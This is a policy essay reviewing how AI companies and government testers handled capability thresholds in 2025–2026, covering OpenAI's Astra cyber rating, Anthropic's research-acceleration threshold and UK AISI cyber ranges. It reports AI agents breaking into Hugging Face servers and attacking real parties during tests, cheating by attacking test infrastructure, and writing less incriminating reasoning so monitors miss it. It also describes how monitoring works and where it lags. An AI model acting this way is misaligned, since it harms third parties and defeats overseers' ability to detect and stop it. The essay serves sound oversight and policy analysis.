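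RAND similarly recommends that the US government spend money now to keep its options open, according to *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026). RAND's reason is that nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go. The government could, for example, fund safety research, ways to verify future agreements between countries, and emergency plans for officials to use in a crisis. These take time to prepare, but the government can start without predicting when AI will reach a particular ability.

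### An essay in *Qiushi*

Official assumptions may already be changing in China. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November.

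This goes well beyond the dangers named in AI Plus, which the State Council issued fifteen months earlier. Its safety section listed opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias.

In the essay, Qing Yuan also questions whether anyone can plan around a known level of ability. Qing Yuan argues that traditional assessments cannot predict the limits of advanced agents, so regulators are always trying to regulate abilities that keep changing. Countries often need years to negotiate a single technical standard, and by the time they act, a risk may have spread widely. Qing Yuan therefore recommends rules that governments can adjust as AI changes, and limits that nobody may cross. Anthropic gave similar reasons for no longer defining its safety levels in advance.

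Earlier articles on *Qiushi*'s website were less alarmed. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) described AI as a new kind of production tool with no will of its own, and warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, "The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?"). In July, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong Yan (2026) responded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction (*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, "Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?").

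These are three different authors, and Yang's article first appeared in another journal, so the sequence doesn't prove that the Party leadership has changed its mind. But the essay was not an isolated warning. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks.

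In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, according to the same post, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst". Qing Yuan also does not ask anyone to slow down, and asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to make full use of AI in the economy.

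Four days after it appeared, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of their meeting adds little detail.

The essay does not change the targets of AI Plus. The State Council still wants more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and agents by the end of next year, and it has scheduled no review at which it could consider whether agents that might escape human control should spread that quickly.

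## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Company thresholds are easier to check than government targets for 2030 or 2035, because Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least five crossings between May 2025 and November 2026. For most of them, we can compare when the company wrote the threshold, when it first gave warning, and which safeguards it had ready.

### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic first described its third safety level, ASL-3, in September 2023 and activated it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 20 months later. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though they hadn't shown that it could.

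Anthropic had started preparing well before, and published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. To prevent misuse, it would vary access by type of customer, screen requests and answers in real time, review conversations afterwards with slower classifiers, and respond quickly to new ways around the restrictions. To protect the model weights, it planned measures ranging from requiring several people to authorise access to planting fake weights that would expose intruders. Many of these controls were already in place, and Anthropic had seven months to finish the rest.

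Even so, Anthropic relaxed the security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it had to comply, by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic's policy at the time would have allowed interim measures until they were.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its misuse classifiers that had lasted eleven months before it noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

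OpenAI later recalled that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described how it was strengthening its safeguards and expanding its tests. Within about three months it began treating a model as High, again because it could not rule out that the model had the ability. OpenAI had given this warning while its models were still below the threshold, but a year later it did not manage to do the same for cyberattack.

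### From High to Critical in cyberattack

When OpenAI released its first High model for cyberattack in February 2026, Critical became the next threshold, still without any specified safeguards.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | Published its first framework, including a Critical level for cyberattack |
| 15 April 2025 | Published the second version, with no safeguards specified for Critical |
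| February 2026 | Released its first High model |
| After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 | Paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August 2026 | Said it could not rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 August 2026 | Said it needed to go beyond its current framework |
| 28 August 2026 | Restarted its largest training run |
| 1 September 2026 | Declared Astra Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | Released Astra |

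OpenAI described the danger in December 2023, almost 32 months before the first alarm. Its first Critical model came six to seven months after its first High model, and the release came 27 days after the alarm. Only the 27 days count as lead time in the sense used here, because the long wait before the alarm gave OpenAI no information about when such a model would arrive.

OpenAI ran the tests "over the past few days", reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day, but Astra already existed by then. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High, and Astra reached Critical one generation later. When models improve by a whole level in one generation, a company that tests only finished or nearly finished models will get no warning until the dangerous model is at least nearly finished.

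### What the tests found

To decide whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with attacks that experts helped set up. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than Sol did, and used far less text. It also found two unreported flaws during the test and used them in an attack.

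The experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that had extra protection against attack. Opening a file in the browser was enough for Astra's attack to escape the sandbox, which is meant to contain web content, and run commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical through attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems, but OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system. A model can also meet it through new strategies for complete attacks, but OpenAI published no example of one. Either OpenAI had more evidence than it published or it chose to be cautious, which was the right choice with a model this capable.

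### What OpenAI delayed

The best-known delay came when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, because other models had broken into Hugging Face. The pause had little to do with the threshold. OpenAI also stopped running any model in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided workload by workload what could resume.

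The threshold led to a further slowdown from 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, as its framework required. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to secure environments first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

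OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) until 28 August. It said the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so the delay mostly affected those versions. OpenAI never published an original release date for Astra itself, so it is unknown how long customers had to wait for it. On 1 September OpenAI still declined to give a time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and it released the model two days later.

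OpenAI never stopped all development, although its 2025 framework required it to halt at Critical until it had specified safeguards. It continued smaller-scale training throughout August and restarted the big run four days before it declared Astra Critical. On the day of the declaration, it specified the safeguards a Critical model needs and announced that Astra's were good enough for release. The 25 days between "cannot rule out" and "Critical" gave OpenAI time to finish this work before the requirement to halt formally applied. That may have been sensible, but nobody outside the company had time to examine the new standard before OpenAI decided that its own model met it.

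### The safeguards OpenAI built

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without authorisation. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In a set of tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

A determined attacker would try more than once. Suppose someone makes ten attempts, and each has an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals. The chance that at least one succeeds is

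1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 percent. For Sol, with a 41 percent chance each time, it is more than 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards can still stop a request that the model accepts, so this doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. But it shows why OpenAI also needed classifiers, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and limits on who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Those limits have a cost, which OpenAI acknowledges: they also get in the way of agencies and businesses that want to fix their own software.

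For the second danger, OpenAI relied on alignment training and monitoring. It recreated some of the circumstances of the Hugging Face breach by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never tried to.

The largest change was to monitoring. Before August, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its most important training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model.

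In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model that can break out of a browser could therefore carry on for as long as an hour after the system finds a problem.

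OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored. If the company's total supply of computation were fixed, it would have to do about a sixth less of the monitored work, since 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. Using this substantial amount of computation for monitoring is good evidence that OpenAI took the alarm seriously. But the system depends partly on what a model writes while reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

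### Still no new framework

On 18 August OpenAI promised to update its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and to better reflect future models. Most of the existing text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. As recently as 28 May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

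OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), its newest account of its safeguards, covers research, use inside the company and release to customers. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an order to do so. This is better than what it had in July, though the 35 seconds start only once someone or something has given the order.

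The November text describes safeguards for OpenAI's current models and is not a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. By then, the April 2025 version was almost 20 months old, and OpenAI had said three and a half months earlier that the framework needed extending.

The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers both accounts). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI disbanded the team only weeks before its first Critical alarm.

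### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research more gradually. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, then its lower threshold. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so depended on more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

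Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's risk of sabotage that same day, because it had promised at the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to do so for every clearly more capable successor. This was a good way to handle an uncertain threshold, since the company did much of the required work without having to settle whether the model had crossed it. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold, so the crossing may never have an official date.

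The rewritten policy introduced Risk Reports. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and concluded in May that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. The newest report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. By then Anthropic's models had reached the top of its best task-based research tests, so those tests could no longer detect improvement. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

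Anthropic's threshold requires AI progress to double in speed. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and Anthropic considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

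In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also published a broader assessment. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

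Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

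One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects. The case is unusual because Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had a model that clearly met it. That should give the company some time to prepare, but it has not said which future models it means or when it expects them.

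Anthropic's safeguards may not be ready. It plans to respond to this threshold by keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI monitor them, among other measures. The deadline in its roadmap is 1 January 2027, 52 days after the announcement, and the broad security improvements are due almost eight months after the announcement. In October, Anthropic did finish its automated system for attacking its own safeguards. It says it is still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and will publish more. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists the July version of the policy as the current one.

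### Why a doubling is a late signal

Anthropic could have chosen a threshold that gave more warning. When it revised its policy in April 2026, it clarified that the threshold was a doubling in the speed of overall AI progress, not in its researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how different the two measures are. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

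In Anthropic's illustrative figures, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If computation still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 81/3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three years of progress at the old rate (3³ = 27).

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments are about equally important, so that with a fixed amount of computation, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour:

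pace ∝ √labour.

Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, so a company needs four to nine times as much research labour (2² to 3²). Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten, because good ideas become harder to find as a company uses up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Under the same assumptions, if AI had doubled the researchers' effective labour, algorithms would have improved √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast, well below the doubling threshold. A company watching the overall pace could easily have mistaken this for ordinary variation. The assumptions are crude, and researchers are poor judges of their own productivity, but a lower threshold based on labour could have given Anthropic a useful early warning.

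Anthropic has begun to publish related figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, reports the share of the company's research that AI does by itself, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computation. None of these measures has a threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, but in April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding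 them was less clear.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about six to ten weeks.

Anthropic's decision to restrict the model suggests that a company can respond sensibly without a threshold. But Anthropic could also have left the model unrestricted without breaking its policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks out of the main dangers covered in these reports. Anthropic argues that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but this became harder to accept after its competitor declared a model Critical.

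### Did the thresholds work?

The case that the thresholds worked is fairly strong. OpenAI recognised Astra's abilities as a type of danger it had described years earlier, and slowed its work the day after reaching that conclusion. It gave up computing power, delayed its largest training run and restricted the most dangerous uses of a product it wanted to sell. Without a threshold, staff who wanted to take these steps would first have had to persuade colleagues that the model was dangerous enough to justify them. Both companies also had safeguards against biological misuse when they first needed them in 2025.

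The argument that the safeguards came too late is stronger for protection against theft and against the model's own actions than for filters against misuse. A company that controls its model's release date, as OpenAI did with Astra, can wait until it judges its misuse filters to be ready. But the other protections are needed as soon as the model can do harm. Astra already had its abilities when OpenAI ran the tests in early August, and some of this protection came only afterwards.

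| Crossing | First warning | End point | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for biology | June 2025 | First model treated as High, summer 2025 | At most about 3 months |
| OpenAI, Critical for cyberattack: misuse | 7 August 2026 | Release, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| OpenAI, Critical for cyberattack: theft and unauthorised actions | 7 August 2026 | Model already existed | None |
| Anthropic, automated research, from the August Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Declared met, 10 November 2026 | 88 days |
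| Anthropic, automated research, from the amended filing | 2 November 2026 | Declared met, 10 November 2026 | 8 days |

OpenAI could not have designed some details of its protections before seeing the model, but most of what it added in August was fairly general: isolated networks, encrypted copies of the model, fewer standing access rights and monitoring of every run that used tools. It could have started on all of this in February, when its first High model made Critical the next step, at least five months before the alarm.

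The Hugging Face breach supports this. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards it used for released products would have prevented the breach, but OpenAI had switched them off for the models its staff were testing, as part of the testing procedure. Its thresholds had encouraged it to think mainly about release, since the High level requires safeguards against misuse only by the time a model is released.

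On balance, the thresholds led developers to slow down but not to prepare early. OpenAI could have started building general protections six months sooner without a better forecast.

### What five cases can prove

Astra is a single case, but it is well documented. It shows that a leading company can build a model at the highest level in its framework before specifying the safeguards for that level, and that such a company will sometimes accept costly delays.

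Five cases are too few to show how reliable the system is. None of these crossings is known to have led to a catastrophe, but if each had a 45 percent chance of causing one, all five would still pass safely about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance, the record therefore only just rules out a failure rate of 45 percent, and only if the cases are independent. They probably are not, because they come from two companies with similar methods.

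The sample is also selective because it includes only crossings that the company noticed and announced. It would leave out any ability that the tests missed, and those cases have the worst lead times. The dates also depend on how the companies word their reports. If Anthropic had written in August that its acceleration was roughly two, as METR suggested, instead of "not yet" two, outsiders would have had a clearer warning three months before the threshold was met.

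METR's review of Anthropic's private data comes closest to an independent check on any of these cases. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share the assessment's main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can compare METR's verdict with Anthropic's but cannot reproduce the analysis of most of the evidence.

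## What government testers have measured

METR could examine Anthropic's private data only because the company allowed it, and most government testers also depend on developers' consent. Government testers have still produced some of the best public evidence on how quickly models improve, especially at hacking. Their experience also shows how quickly a test can go out of date.

### Who can test a model, and when

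The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests models before and after release. Companies give it access voluntarily. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, says AISI deliberately makes the test conditions permissive by giving models access to the open internet and disabling some of their safety filters. These tests show what a model can do, which may be much more than an ordinary customer can get out of it.

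In July, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to test models before release. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to a security executive quoted in CPO Magazine. CAISI also tests models that are already public. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company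 DeepSeek.

Neither institute can stop a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) praises companies for allowing the tests, but argues that the tests achieve little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company has no duty to listen to them. This is a fair criticism of the tests as a safeguard, but it matters less for their other purpose of telling governments and the public what models can do.

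The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it, for example when the office can't tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying with the AI Act. The Act sets no regular schedule for these evaluations, so the office normally relies on what companies report about themselves.

| | UK (AISI) | US (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
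|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory on request since August 2026 |
| Usual timing | Before and after release | Before release, plus some public models | Company reports around release; own evaluations when needed |
| Publication | Results on notable models and occasional trend updates | Evaluations of some models | No fixed schedule for evaluations |

### The American review process

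The US government has returned to pre-release testing after moving away from it. In January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. On 2 June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House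 called off a planned signing in May because of concerns that the order would hold back innovation.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. With Mythos Preview, for example, the government would have had its 30 days before the restricted release in April. That would help officials warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but a developer that needed many months to build a safeguard would still need an earlier warning.

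The process also covers only part of the danger, because the agencies set the threshold by a model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might fall outside the review, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check the details. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may read it, and whether companies can still share their models with foreign governments. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing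 system.

Conner's question about foreign governments matters a great deal to AISI, because most leading models are American. At least one test went ahead after August. In November, AISI examined a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Access within the US government has been uneven too. Axios (2026) reported that while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did not. That agency helps protect civilian networks, so it had an obvious use for the model.

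### The first simulated networks

AISI has had to keep making its hacking tests harder. It started in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved to "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of data. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed such challenges 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

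These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with weak security. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Nobody defends the network during the test, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

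In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps helps testers look ahead because they can see models getting closer before any of them succeeds.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes equipment that controls industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test didn't measure how well it could attack the machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested by May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

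The rise from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18 percent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model. A test of an early version may therefore be out of date by the time the developer releases the model.

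### How fast the trend is moving

To measure progress over a longer period, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take. It has timed experts on over a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes for an 80 percent success rate.

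If the time horizon doubles every D months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/D).

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it cut its estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. The new estimate is close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from METR's results on software tasks, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

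Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate suggested. AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate covers progress before these two models and probably understates the pace since.

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. Counting from September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, a doubling time of 8 months would put the eight-hour mark at roughly the start of 2029, while 4.7 months would put it around August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

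Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, so part of the difference could come from the choice of starting point. But a company that used either estimate to schedule its safeguards would have been more than a year late.

AISI could only just measure the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and it has so few long tasks that one unusually easy or hard one can change the result. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. The limit keeps results comparable over time but restricts what the models can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

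### Zero Energy

AISI next built a harder network, called Zero Energy, which simulates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The network has automated security controls and follows many standard defensive practices.

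The most important difference is that AISI deliberately did not plant a way into Zero Energy, whereas on The Last Ones a model had to find a route that the designers knew was there. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim on Zero Energy was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

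| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

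Although twelve runs is a small sample, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them, so its true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 78 percent. A model with a 78 percent chance of success in each run would succeed in all twelve only about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Sol's failures are less conclusive, because AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

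Both Astra models went beyond known techniques. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI says its results show that the models can plan and complete a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which fills a gap in the evidence OpenAI published for its Critical rating.

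### What the result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. There was also no security team watching the network, so a model whose activity is easy to detect could succeed on Zero Energy and still get caught in a real company. The network is smaller than most corporate ones and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker less to search through but also fewer ways in.

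AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra could break into such a network from outside. The mistake matters less when comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones, because models also started inside the network in The Last Ones.

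A useful comparison for the five-hour run would be the time a team of human experts needs for the same attack. Some news reports instead compared the run with the five months AISI had spent building the network, but as Thesis9 points out, building a network is a different task from breaking into it.

The limits can make the models look worse than they are, as well as better. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that succeeds every time may be capable of much more than the test requires.

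The result came too late to warn the public. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. OpenAI had at most a week to use the findings before release. The public learned of them two weeks after that report, when GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months.

### How hard a new test has to be

Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote after the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The table shows how quickly AISI's hacking tests now stop being useful.

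| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level challenges | No model could complete one before April 2025 | 73 percent success in April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 | 6 of 10 by May |
| Cooling Tower | Unsolved in April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts by May |
| Zero Energy | Every completed run by both Astra models, the first time AISI used it | |

Part of the difficulty is that models keep improving while testers build. Suppose a test takes c months to build and should then stay hard for u months. If the time horizon doubles every D months, the test must be

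2^((c + u)/D)

times as long as the tasks models can do when building starts. With five months of building and a doubling time of 4.7 months, testers have to aim about twice as high just to match the best models on the day they finish. To keep the test hard for a year after that, they have to aim 12 times as high. At the older estimate of 8 months, a factor of 4.4 would have been enough.

AISI can't easily apply this rule to its networks. It considers Zero Energy much harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. A network with no planted route also has no fixed list of steps, which makes it harder to score a model's partial progress.

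Partial credit matters on a very hard test because, without it, every model might score zero for a year and the next one 100 percent, so testers would learn of the danger only once it had arrived. Results on the Zero Energy network came close to this. Sol, which OpenAI rated High, never succeeded, and Astra, which it rated Critical, never failed in a completed run. The network separates the two levels very well, but its results gave no warning that a model was about to move from High to Critical.

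A test can still be useful after models start to pass it every time. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Astra ever failed, but AISI could see that the newer model had improved because it needed a little over a third of the time and about 40 percent of the money ($168 a run, down from $429). At the lower cost, an attacker could afford to try many more companies.

AISI had predicted in April that tests on undefended networks would soon no longer show differences between the best models. It planned new networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, like those of security staff. Zero Energy has the stronger controls but no active defenders. In the next version, AISI will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks by a model that already has access to part of it. It also plans to test other companies' models, which will show whether only OpenAI has reached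 this level.

### A yearly report that needed updates

The International AI Safety Report is produced much more slowly. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The experts who write it review existing research instead of testing models themselves.

The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues added shorter updates in October and November 2025 because they thought AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The updates reduced the longest gap between publications from about 12 months to eight and a half.

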